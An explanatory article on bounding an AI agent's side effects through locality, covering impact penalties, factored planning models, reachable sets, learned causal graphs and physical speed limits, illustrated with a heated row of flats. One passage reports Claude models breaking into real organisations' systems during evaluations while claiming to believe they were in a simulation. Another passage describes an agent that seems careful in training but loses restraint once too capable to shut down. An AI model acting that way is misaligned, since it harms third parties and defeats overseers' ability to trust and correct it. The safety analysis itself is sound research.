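# Using the locality of an agent's influence to bound and check its side effects

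## What it means for an agent's influence to be local

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that tidies an office, a program that books travel, or a controller that keeps a room warm. A *side effect* is a change that the agent causes but that its task did not call for. Some attempts to limit side effects rely on *locality*, the property that an agent's actions affect only a limited part of the world, or affect distant parts only weakly. If a heating controller cannot change anything outside its own building, nobody needs to work out what it might do to the next town. This reasoning holds only if the controller's influence is in fact confined to the building, and relying on it requires some way to check that.

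### Why a list of harms runs out

The usual example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could also short a socket or damage a wall, and a designer who penalises those too will still miss other harms. Leaving something out of the objective amounts to saying it doesn't matter, so an agent that optimises hard may wreck it for even a tiny gain on the task.

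*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a designer who keeps patching an AI's goal to prevent harm. The designer adds a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then clauses about lost happiness and lost free will. The designer has to add more clauses as the AI gains power, because a more powerful AI can do more kinds of damage.

Permissions are shorter to write down than prohibitions, because a designer who names a *permitted region*, the set of places or variables that the agent may change, rules out everything else without listing it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains both kinds of list. Its examples of side effects, which include spending money, sending emails and deleting files, are clearly incomplete. It also calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy", with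 fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Software could enforce most of those fields.

But a permitted region is only a rule, and the agent may be able to break it. Even if the agent obeys the rule, the effects of its actions inside the region may spread outside. Locality is the further claim that these effects stay inside the region or don't spread far beyond it.

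### Change compared with what?

Someone also has to say how much change is too much. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, fit most proposals into one formula:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The *baseline* $b_t$ is the state the world would have reached under some imagined course of events, usually one in which the agent does nothing. The *impact measure* $d$ measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and the weight $\lambda$ is the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of deviation.

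Armstrong and Levinstein had written the same idea as $U = u - \mu R$, but they required the task score $u$ to have an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise, a large enough gain on the task outweighs the penalty for any amount of impact. The penalty weight is also hard to set. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer who lowers $\lambda$ step by step may go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

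The agent's starting state is a poor baseline. As Amodei and colleagues point out, an agent penalized for every departure from that state will resist all change, including natural change and changes made by other people. Most proposals therefore use a course of events as the baseline instead. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on, and they make that world a real possibility by sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. However, doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash.

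A more basic difficulty, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the fundamental challenge, is that every action physically changes things throughout its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal moving at the speed of light could reach. Their best-known remedy is to describe the world coarsely, by millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise the AI for shifting the probabilities of those variables' values. Locality looks like a shortcut, because the Dhaka variable can be left out if the agent's actions cannot reach Dhaka.

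Proposals for limiting side effects often take the locality of an agent's influence as given, a shortcut that has to be justified. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that low impact is hard even to define, and asks researchers to say openly which part of the problem their solution takes as solved.

### One heated flat

Suppose a controller in flat 0 of a long row of flats has the task of keeping that flat warm. Some heat leaks through the walls and warms the neighbouring flats, which is not part of the task.

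Control engineers have long used heated rooms as a test case. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) has a ring of rooms, each exchanging heat with its two neighbours, and *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) has a ten-room building with random disturbances, in which the controller must keep average temperatures between 18 and 21.8 °C. Cut the ring open and lengthen it, and the 2017 model describes the row:

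$$\Delta T_i = \alpha(T_{i-1} - T_i) + \alpha(T_{i+1} - T_i) - \beta(T_i - T_{\text{out}}) + \eta\, u_i\,(T_{\text{heater}} - T_i)$$

$T_i$ is the current temperature of flat $i$, and $\Delta T_i$ is its change in one step. The two $\alpha$ terms are heat exchanged with the neighbours, and the $\beta$ term is heat escaping outdoors, where the temperature is $T_{\text{out}}$. The last term is heat from the flat's own heater, which has temperature $T_{\text{heater}}$ and setting $u_i$, and $\eta$ is how strongly the heater warms the flat.

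If every other heater is off, the baseline is the same row with the heater in flat 0 off as well. The outdoor temperature is the same in both versions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and a cold snap does not count against the controller. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and the controller holds flat 0 ten degrees above its baseline, then once temperatures settle, the flats next door are 5 degrees warmer than they would have been, the next ones 2.5, then 1.25, and so on in both directions. (Flat 1 stays 5 degrees warmer because in each step it gains $0.1 \times (10 + 2.5 - 10) = 0.25$ degrees from its neighbours and loses an extra $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$ outdoors.) Ten flats away, the difference is about a hundredth of a degree.

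Whether that is a large side effect depends on how it is measured. If the permitted region is flat 0, the warming in all the other flats adds up to 20 degrees, twice the warming in flat 0. But the largest change beyond flat 5 is about 0.16 degrees.

### Hard limits, fading influence and channel limits

A *hard limit* means that an action cannot change anything outside a given region within a given time. The update rule contains one, because heat moves one flat per step. A heater setting chosen at step 0 changes flat 0 at step 1 and flat 1 at step 2, and it makes exactly zero difference to flat 5 before step 6. The speed of light is a similar hard limit in the real world, but light covers the Earth's diameter in under a twentieth of a second, so the limit protects very little on this planet.

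With *fading influence*, effects reach everywhere but shrink with distance by a known factor, which in the settled row is one half per flat. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) uses a formal version of this for networks of many agents, called the "exponential decay property". Under this property, changing everything more than $\kappa$ links away from a node changes that node's expected long-run reward by at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\rho$ is less than 1.

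*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) shows how a hard limit can produce this decay. If each node's next state depends only on its neighbourhood, and each agent reacts only to its neighbourhood, an effect from $\kappa+1$ links away takes $\kappa+1$ steps to arrive. These models discount a reward $t$ steps ahead by a factor of $\gamma^t$. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, the discounted rewards from step $\kappa+1$ onwards therefore sum to at most $\bar r\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the decay property with $\rho = \gamma$. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) restates the same result.

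For safety purposes, this result is weaker than it looks. The argument does not show that the disturbance gets smaller as it spreads. The disturbance could grow at every link and the bound would still hold, because the bound gives little weight to late effects. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound also allows changes ten links away to move a node's long-run reward by about 90 out of a possible 100. The 2024 paper notes that decay can be faster than $\gamma$ under assumptions about mixing, roughly that the effects of the network's past states fade quickly. That faster decay would come from the network's dynamics rather than from the choice of discount.

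A *channel limit* means that an agent's effects can leave only through a known interface, such as a text output. The sealed rooms that some researchers propose for AI systems are an extreme case. The controller in flat 0 acts through one number, its heater setting. If it can also send messages to the tenant's phone, it has a second channel, and the effect of a message does not halve with each flat as the heater's effect does.

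Amodei and colleagues discuss a measure of this kind called empowerment, the most information an agent can pass to its future surroundings through its choice of actions. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and would have more if it had a key. But they also describe a button that cuts the power to a million houses, where the choice of whether to press it carries only one bit. Limiting the information an agent can pass on therefore bounds its effects only if somebody also knows what that information controls.

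### True in the model, false in the building

A claim of locality can be about the world itself or about a *world model*, which is a description of how the world works. The agent plans with one world model and a checker reasons with another, so it matters which model the claim is about. The claim can be true of the world or either model without being true of the other two.

Suppose the controller plans with a model of flat 0 alone, as if the walls insulated perfectly. Its impact measure for the flats next door stays at zero whatever it does, so the penalty never restrains it, and those flats still warm by five degrees. However, a controller with this false model will not overheat its own flat *in order to* change flat 1, at least until it learns that the flats are linked. In the opposite case, the walls do insulate but the controller models them as leaky. The neighbours are safe, but flat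 0 is probably too cold, because the controller limits its heating to avoid a penalty for damage it cannot do.

Local models take little computing time, which gives checkers their own reason to assume locality. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* compares one model of a whole building with a collection of small models, one per room. Even when each small model also tracked the two neighbouring rooms, the computing time was negligible next to that of the whole-building model. Results from the small models are sound only if those models allow for everything that gets in from outside. A checker who doesn't know about a ventilation shaft between flat 0 and flat 40 can correctly prove a bound for the model that is wrong for the building. Even the exact zero in flat 5 before step 6 comes from dividing time into steps, because in a continuous-time version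 of the same model a trace of heat reaches every flat at once.

Something similar has happened with software agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems during tests. The prompt said there was no internet access, and the evaluators believed this, but the connection was live. Anthropic first explained that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. In September 2026 it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements, and that it now thought their reasoning had been biased towards the simulation story. In the most serious case, clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did until that evidence became unambiguous. An agent's stated belief that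 its actions stay local is therefore poor evidence of what its world model contains and of how it would act if it no longer held that belief.

OpenAI has a rule that the assistant should act as if side effects are real, even when it is probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. An agent that followed this rule would behave the same whether or not it believed it was in a simulation. The exception weakens the rule, because the prompt in Anthropic's tests did describe the environment as a simulation.

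### A universe in two halves

How much would locality give if it were perfect? Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, considers an extreme case in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. People live in the left half of a universe. They write a utility function, a numerical score for whole histories of the universe, and give it to a powerful AI in the right half. After that nothing passes between the halves in either direction. Turner assumes that the score is a sum over the two:

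$$u(h) = u(h_{\text{left}}) + u(h_{\text{right}})$$

The AI's actions cannot change the expected value of the left-hand term, so its choice between any two actions depends only on the right half. Seizing power over the people on the left would gain it nothing, even if its utility function were badly wrong. Arguments about dangerous AI often start from Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. One commenter objected that an AI alone in its half would still pursue these, and Turner agreed. The example shows only that whether an AI that seeks resources also harms people depends on how the environment is built.

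Most of the alignment problem remains after the separation. An AI that optimises an incomplete objective still produces poor results, human values are still hard to write down, and training may still leave the AI with goals its designers didn't specify. If alignment failed, people would probably lose the right half of the universe but stay alive in the left half.

Several commenters thought that the separation made the AI safe only by making it useless. One argued that if people care mainly about their own civilisation, partitioning the AI off just puts a very low weight on everything it does, and that one can lower the stakes of any problem by not caring about the outcome. Turner answered that something that can easily kill you is higher-stakes to operate than something that can't. Both points seem right, which would mean that the separation makes the AI safer to operate but less useful.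 Another commenter suggested giving up less by handing over the Moon or Pluto, which are worth little to anybody now. A different objection was that people could never correct the AI through feedback, since any report of its behaviour would let it affect them, and that this rules out many promising approaches to alignment. Turner had not meant the two halves as a proposal, or as a good world in which to work on alignment.

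Turner cautions that the argument assumes something like causal decision theory, on which an agent values an action by what the action brings about. Under other theories, Turner suggests, the AI might commit itself to making the right half as bad as possible by human standards unless the left half goes the way it wants. No signal crosses between the halves, but the people care about both and could predict the threat, so a hard limit on causal influence does not rule out influence through prediction.

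The flats in the row are not completely separated, so the argument is weaker in this case. An agent that cares about flat 10 has a reason to heat harder. That reason is small, because the effect on flat 10 is only a hundredth of a degree, but it grows with how much the agent has at stake in that flat.

So any safety case built on locality has to state, at every step, how large a change the agent could cause, where and by when, and who could check that bound without taking the agent's word. In Turner's universe the bound is zero, but nobody inside could confirm it, because observing the other half would require information to cross the gap. In the row, somebody ten doors down can at least hang up a thermometer, though it would have to distinguish a hundredth of a degree from the warmth of a boiling kettle.

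## Listing the parts of the world and what the agent can reach

To bound what the controller can change, a checker needs a list of the things that could change and, for each one, a list of what directly affects it. Since the 1990s, researchers in automated planning have had a standard form for such lists called the *factored Markov decision process*. They developed it because most planning problems have too many states to write out one by one, but it also gives a quick way to work out what an action can affect.

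### Variables and their parents

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$, the chance that the world moves from state $x$ to state $x'$ when the agent takes action $a$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state, not on how the world got there. Suppose the row has 81 flats, with flat 0 in the middle, and each flat can be at one of ten temperatures. The row then has $10^{81}$ states, too many to list in a table.

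A *factored model* splits the state into variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, here one temperature per flat. Each variable has *parents*, the variables whose current values directly affect its next value. One huge table then becomes a product of small ones:

$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_{i} P(x_i' \mid u_i, a)$$

where $u_i$ stands for the current values of the parents of $X_i$. The parents of flat 7 are flats 6, 7 and 8, so for each action its table needs only a thousand lines. An arrow from every parent to its child turns the model into a diagram, the *influence graph*.

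Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, used this structure to find approximate plans for problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. Their main example resembles the row of flats. An administrator looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at a time or do nothing. In one version, a working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if the machine before it is working and 0.475 if that machine has failed. Failures therefore spread from neighbour to neighbour, much as heat does. A reboot directly changes only the chosen machine.

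Doing nothing also gives the model a baseline. Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, define $\text{Effects}[a]$ as the set of variables whose next-step probabilities under action $a$ differ from those under a default action. If the default is "heater off", the set for turning the heater on contains only the temperature of flat 0.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that if there is no arrow from $X$ to $Y$, the current value of $X$ is irrelevant to predicting $Y$ one step ahead. $X$ may still affect $Y$ two steps later through another variable.

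### Following the arrows

Longer routes show up when the checker follows the arrows. Let $R_1$ be the set of variables that the agent's available actions can change directly, and for each later step let

$$R_{t+1} = R_1 \cup \{\, Y : Y \text{ has at least one parent in } R_t \,\}$$

$R_t$ is the *reachable set* after $t$ steps. A variable outside it has exactly the same probabilities at step $t$ as under the baseline, because neither its table nor anything feeding into it has changed. Computing $R_t$ takes little time even for a large graph and uses no temperatures or leak rates.

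With heat leaks only, $R_1$ contains flat 0, $R_2$ contains flats −1 to 1, and $R_3$ contains flats −2 to 2. So after $t$ steps the controller has affected at most $t$ flats on each side (more precisely $t-1$, since the first step warms only flat 0). This is the same hard limit that the update rule gave earlier.

Suppose that all 81 flats have electric heaters on one shared fuse, and that the controller can overload it by turning its own heater to full. The model needs one more variable, the state of the fuse, which is a parent of every temperature in the row. $R_1$ now contains flat 0 and the fuse, and $R_2$ contains everything. If the flats were at 20 °C and it is 0 °C outside, the leak rate of 0.05 used earlier makes every flat one degree colder than it would have been one step after the fuse blows. If the controller could affect other flats only through the walls, it could not have changed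 the temperature of flat 40 before step 41, and the eventual change there would have been about a hundred-billionth of a degree.

A checker might know about the fuse, draw all 81 arrows from it to the flats, and leave out only the arrow from the controller's heater to the fuse. The calculation then still gives three flats at step 2, with no sign that anything is wrong. The bound depends on the shortest path to each variable, and a single arrow can shorten nearly all of those paths. A wrongly added arrow does much less harm, because it makes the reachable set too big. The checker may then forbid something harmless, but the bound still holds.

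The fuse blows only above a certain load, so the arrow to it matters only some of the time. Guestrin and colleagues call this context-specific structure. In their example, a factory cell that anodizes metal may receive parts from any other cell, but while the order is for cylindrical parts, it depends only on the cells that have a lathe. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) draws a separate network for each action, and a definition in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) lets the dependencies vary with both the state and the action. In such a model, there is no arrow from the heater to the fuse when the heater runs at half power, so a cap on the heater setting would restore the old bound. But the load also depends on the neighbours, so a cap that is low enough in October may be too high in January. Whoever sets the cap has to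 allow for the most that everyone else could be drawing.

### A planner that changes only what it may

A user can mark on the list of variables which ones the agent may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planner that works this way. The paper calls the variables features and sorts them into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the free features and must never change the locked ones. It has not been told whether it may change the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

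The planner chooses numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected (discounted) number of times the agent will take action $a$ in state $s$, so as to maximise total reward:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{with } x(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

A further constraint makes the numbers consistent with the transition probabilities. The result is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The paper calls the solution a safely-optimal policy. The restriction applies to the states the agent visits rather than to its actions, so it also covers indirect effects. If the model includes the fuse and its arrows, and the fuse is locked, the planner will never overload it.

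In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Two others require moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth goes around the boxes but still needs the door. Asking the user about everything would be tedious, and the robot needs to ask only about features that some best plan would change, given some possible set of answers. An algorithm finds these features by planning with nothing locked and noting which unknown features the plan changes. It then locks various subsets of those features and plans again until no new ones turn up. Here it finds the carpet, one door and two boxes. It leaves out another box and another door because no best plan changes them. It also skips 11 of the 16 subsets of the four features, since plans it has already found cover them.

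The robot may then ask one question about at most $k$ features. Let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the best safe plan after the robot asks about the set $Q$, if the features the user would really allow it to change are $C$. The maximum regret of $Q$ is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked about some other set $Q'$ of the same size:

$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\, C} \; \big[\, u(Q', C) - u(Q, C) \,\big]$$

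The robot asks about the set of features with the smallest maximum regret. This accounts for features that matter only in combination. For example, permission to move a box is useless unless the robot may also open the door behind it.

They tested the rule on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing any other cell carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot had a reason to want permission to cross carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one safe path. The algorithm always found a question as good as checking every possible set did, and it scaled much better, though they show brute-force computing times only for $k$ up to 3. A known greedy method did about as well as the algorithm for small $k$ but did worse as $k$ grew. The algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was largest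 when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant.

These trials measured how good the questions were. They could not have revealed an unsafe action, because the linear program rules those out in a model that the robot knows completely. So the guarantee depends on how accurate the list of features and arrows is.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without any plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. It can stop when it knows either that every feature changed by some candidate plan is free, or that every candidate plan changes at least one locked feature. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free, and prefers questions that are likely to bring it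 closer to one of these conclusions.

Suppose both routes to the switch need feature 1, while one also needs feature 2 and the other feature 3. Features 1, 2 and 3 are free with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. A robot that first asks about the feature most likely to be free needs 2.24 questions on average, while one that starts with feature 1 needs 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. On 6×6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 trials per setting, Zhang and colleagues' two methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, and their methods were far quicker.

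The heated row fits this scheme badly. If flat 1 is locked, no plan that heats flat 0 is safe, because some heat always reaches flat 1, and the robot would correctly prove that it cannot do its job. The 2018 paper mentions finer permissions, such as letting the robot move a box a short distance, and a user could similarly let flat 1 warm by up to five degrees. But the planner would then have many more cases to consider. The planner also compares each feature with its starting value, and the 2020 paper assumes that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them, but temperatures in the row change every evening even if the controller does nothing.

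Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) make a more basic criticism in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. They define negative side effects as effects that the agent's model leaves out, and argue that any model of an open environment will inevitably leave some out. A robot whose model has no rug will push a box across the rug without asking whether it may. They also object that these planners stop when they find no safe plan, even though users often accept a little dirt if avoiding it would make the job take ten times as long. One of their remedies is for a person to rearrange the surroundings. In the row, that could mean giving flat 0 its own fuse, which removes the arrow from the building itself.

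### When a better model connects everything

A designer might also use the reachable set as an impact measure and penalise the agent for each variable it affects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to this in *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. Even the twitch of a thumb pulls very slightly on atoms across the galaxy, which is the difficulty that Armstrong and Levinstein raised about light cones. A weak agent's model contains few causal arrows, so some plans affect fewer variables than others and the penalty favours them. A better model has an arrow from every action to everything. The number of affected variables $N$ is then the same for every action, so an agent that maximises $u - \lambda N$ makes the same choices as one that maximises $u$.

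This is worse because the agent would look careful throughout training, while its model was small, and lose its restraint as its understanding improved, possibly after it had become too intelligent for anyone to shut it down. If the designer scores doing nothing as zero, a small penalty remains, but it is the same for every action. An agent that values the task more than it minds the penalty has no further reason to be careful. Even in the simple row of flats, the count is the same for one degree of heating as for ten, since both reach the same flats.

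A checker who uses their own fixed model avoids part of the problem, because that model does not gain arrows as the agent learns. But the model omits any route that only the agent has discovered.

The natural reply is to count how strong an influence is, not whether it exists. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) gives one definition. Cut an arrow, feed the variable at its end with independent random input in place of the real signal, and measure how far the resulting probabilities are from the original ones:

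$$C_S = D(P \,\|\, P_S)$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution, $P_S$ is the distribution after cutting the set of arrows $S$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A thumb's gravitational pull on a distant galaxy gets a score of almost zero, so the penalty can again differ between actions.

This number is a poor guide to safety because it averages over how the system normally behaves. If the heater overloads the fuse once in a million steps, and nothing else affects the fuse, the arrow between them has a strength of at most about 0.00002 bits. A checker who deletes weak arrows would delete that one, even though the controller can still choose to overload the fuse. For safety, an arrow's strength should be measured by the largest effect the agent could cause with any action available to it.

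In *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that few real problems split perfectly into parts, and they deliberately drop weak dependencies so that an agent can learn from less data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting error as the largest gap between the true transition probabilities and the simplified ones, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. But a small gap at each step can still add up. If a neglected dependency has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of breaking something permanently, the chance that it does so within 10,000 steps is about 63%.

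Yudkowsky also considers a version based on strength, which penalizes the expected distance from the baseline. This requires a measure of distance that still works when the agent switches from modeling the world as atoms to modeling it as quantum fields, which he calls nontrivial in itself. The penalty also fails in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences grow until every action has a large effect. Measuring strength therefore answers the objection only where someone can show that effects stay small as they spread. More modestly, the article suggests using an impact measure to sort a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to the operators. That would give a robot like Zhang's another way to choose its questions.

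### How often learned models miss an arrow

For a row of flats, a person can draw the graph by hand. In most settings an agent or a checker would have to learn it from data, and recent attempts to do this have had mixed results, even in simulation.

Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, examined how many arrows are missing in eight simulated robot tasks, such as a running cheetah and a finger that spins an object. They used the simulator's equations to calculate how much each variable depends on every other. Over a million steps per task, every part of the action affected every state variable at some point. In four of the tasks, every state variable also affected every other, and in the remaining four at most 19% of the possible arrows were always absent. Many more were absent some of the time. For example, the finger and the object move independently while they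 are not touching.

Robot bodies are an unfavourable case because their parts are bolted together. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that in everyday scenes most objects stand still, and that an interaction usually involves only a few of them. But this claim concerns interactions relevant to a given agent, and a side effect is often relevant only to somebody else. For the robot tasks, a model would have to switch arrows on and off. In *WhatIf* (2026), a world model for robot manipulation, the chosen action determines which arrows exist, and the model stores the strength of each arrow separately.

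Ordinary neural networks tend to make the harmless error of including too many dependencies. When Pandaram and colleagues trained simple networks to predict the next state, the networks treated far fewer variables as independent than really were. A reachable set computed from such a network would be too large to be useful, so researchers often add a penalty on the number of arrows, which pushes the model towards leaving some out.

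*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives an example using artificial systems whose true graphs were known. The model recovered the graph perfectly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed 2 to 4 of the 56 to 66 arrows and never added a false one. A planner then used the model to reject actions that looked unsafe. Its violation rate was placed on a scale where 0 is the rate of a planner with the true equations and 1 is the rate of a planner that expects its actions to change nothing. It scored 0.41 with the learned graph and 0.34 with the true one. Most of its mistakes therefore came from errors in the model's estimates of how strongly variables affect each other, although the comparison rests on only two graphs.

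These conditions were also favourable, because the artificial systems had the same mathematical form as the model, and a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value in about half of all training steps. When the model had to construct its own variables instead of using the observed ones, it got about 62 arrows wrong on the larger graphs.

An earlier version of the same study reported a 36-fold safety improvement, which Madapathi has since withdrawn. In every run, the model in that version learned a graph with no arrows. It missed all 8 arrows in the true graph, but the resulting error score of 8 looked nearly perfect. Anyone who computed reachable sets from the learned graph would have concluded that no action affects anything beyond the variable it sets.

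In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), errors in the learned causal graph fell as the researchers disturbed the agents' behaviour more strongly. In one set of navigation tasks, the errors never reached zero because physical constraints produced false causal links in the statistical tests. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, identifies no deployed system that learns as it operates and explicitly uses a causal graph to learn faster.

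An agent that learns from its own behaviour can also miss effects that its usual actions don't reveal. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested teams of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. One system learned a fairly accurate graph of how actions change the players' inventories, but the graph could not represent changes to blocks or creatures because its only variables were inventory items. Most of the graph's errors dated from the first episode and probably survived because the agent never chose the actions that would have exposed them. Likewise, a well-behaved heating controller would never learn about the fuse, because only an overload would reveal the missing arrow. An overload would cut the heating in 81 flats, so a checker would do better to ask for the wiring diagram.

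## Calculating how strong an effect can be at a distance

A complete wiring diagram would show the checker which flats the controller can affect, but not how soon or how much. The timing and size of the effects depend on quantities that an influence graph leaves out, such as how quickly heat passes through a wall.

### How fast an effect can travel

No agent, however capable, can send an effect faster than light, but light crosses the Earth too quickly for this limit to protect anyone here. Even a signal in optical fibre, which travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, reaches the far side of the planet in 0.1 seconds. People take around 0.2 seconds to react to even a simple cue, so by the time an operator pressed a stop button, the effects could be anywhere in the world. If each flat is five metres wide, the limit protects flat 40 for less than a millionth of a second. By contrast,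 an action taken by an agent on Mars could not affect anyone on Earth for at least three minutes.

A cellular automaton has a slower speed limit that is just as strict. It is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and the states of cells at most $r$ places away. If two runs start out the same except in one cell, then after $t$ steps they can differ only within $rt$ places of that cell. As with the reachable set, this is because a difference can spread in one step only to cells whose update depends on a cell where the runs already differ. In Conway's Game of Life, $r = 1$, so nothing crosses the grid faster than one cell per step. The limit depends only on the rule's range, so it holds even for rules that make small changes grow.

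The row of flats has the same kind of cone, but the cone's speed is partly an artefact of the model, because heat moves one flat per step whether a step stands for an hour or a minute. In the continuous-time version, a trace of heat reaches every flat immediately, so the size of the trace is what matters.

Let $\alpha = 0.1$ now be the rate of heat exchange per unit of time, and suppose the controller holds flat 0 ten degrees above its baseline from time 0. To reach flat $d$, the warmth has to cross $d$ walls one after another. Each crossing contributes a factor of $\alpha$, and fitting $d$ crossings in order into a time $t$ contributes $t^d/d!$, so

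$$\text{excess in flat } d \text{ at time } t \;\le\; 10\,\frac{(\alpha t)^d}{d!}$$

Heat can also take detours, but the heat that leaks away from the route more than offsets them. At time 10, flat 10 is at most three millionths of a degree warmer than it would have been. Since $d!$ is at least $(d/e)^d$, the bound is at most $10\,(e\alpha t/d)^d$, which is tiny once $d$ is well above $e\alpha t$. The warmth therefore spreads at a top speed of about $e\alpha$, or about 0.27 flats per unit of time.

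In 1972 Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved a bound of this kind for quantum spin systems, which are lattices of particles that interact with one another. These models have no strict equivalent of a finite speed of light, as *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2010) explains, only an approximate form of locality that it calls quasi-locality. A common version of the bound is

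$$\|[A(t), B]\| \;\le\; c\, e^{-a(d - vt)}$$

Here $B$ is something done at one place at time 0, and $A(t)$ is a measurement made a distance $d$ away at time $t$. The commutator $[A(t), B] = A(t)B - BA(t)$ is zero if $B$ cannot change the measurement's result, and its size limits how large the change can be. The constants $a$, $c$ and $v$ are positive. *Concurrence speed limit and its connection with bounds in many body physics* (2024) describes $v$, the Lieb-Robinson velocity, as an upper limit on how fast information or correlations spread. Outside a cone that widens at speed $v$, the effect falls off exponentially. According to *Lieb-Robinson Bounds in Quantum Many-Body Physics* (2010), this gives such systems approximately the locality that the speed of light gives a field theory. Later work, some of it cited in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics* (2023), extends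 the bound to disordered chains and to systems that exchange energy with their surroundings.

This bound is useful in a safety case because it covers every starting state and every local operation, including whichever one a clever agent would choose. But it assumes that the model includes every interaction. A real crystal can emit light, which is not limited by the crystal's $v$. In the building, heat crosses about a quarter of a flat per unit of time, while a text message reaches the end of the row almost immediately. A checker who relies on the slow speed assumes that nothing faster connects the flats, which is the missing-arrow problem again. The checker therefore has to choose between a limit that no agent can exceed but that rules out very little, and a much tighter limit that fails as soon as the agent finds or builds a faster channel.

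### How quickly the warmth fades

A speed limit is useful only early on. By time 100, the bound just derived allows flat 10 to be more than 27,000 degrees warmer. In the long run, heat loss to the outdoors along the way protects flat 10.

Let $e_i$ be the excess temperature of flat $i$ over the baseline. Once temperatures settle, each unheated flat gains as much extra heat from its neighbours as it loses:

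$$0 = \alpha(e_{i-1} - e_i) + \alpha(e_{i+1} - e_i) - \beta e_i$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, rearranging gives

$$e_i = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + \beta}\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}) = 0.4\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

Suppose that the excess changes by the same factor $\rho$ with each flat, so that $e_d = 10\rho^d$. Then $\rho = 0.4(1 + \rho^2)$, which has the solutions $\rho = 1/2$ and $\rho = 2$. In a long row the excess cannot double with every flat, so it halves. This confirms the earlier figure of about 0.01 degrees ten flats away.

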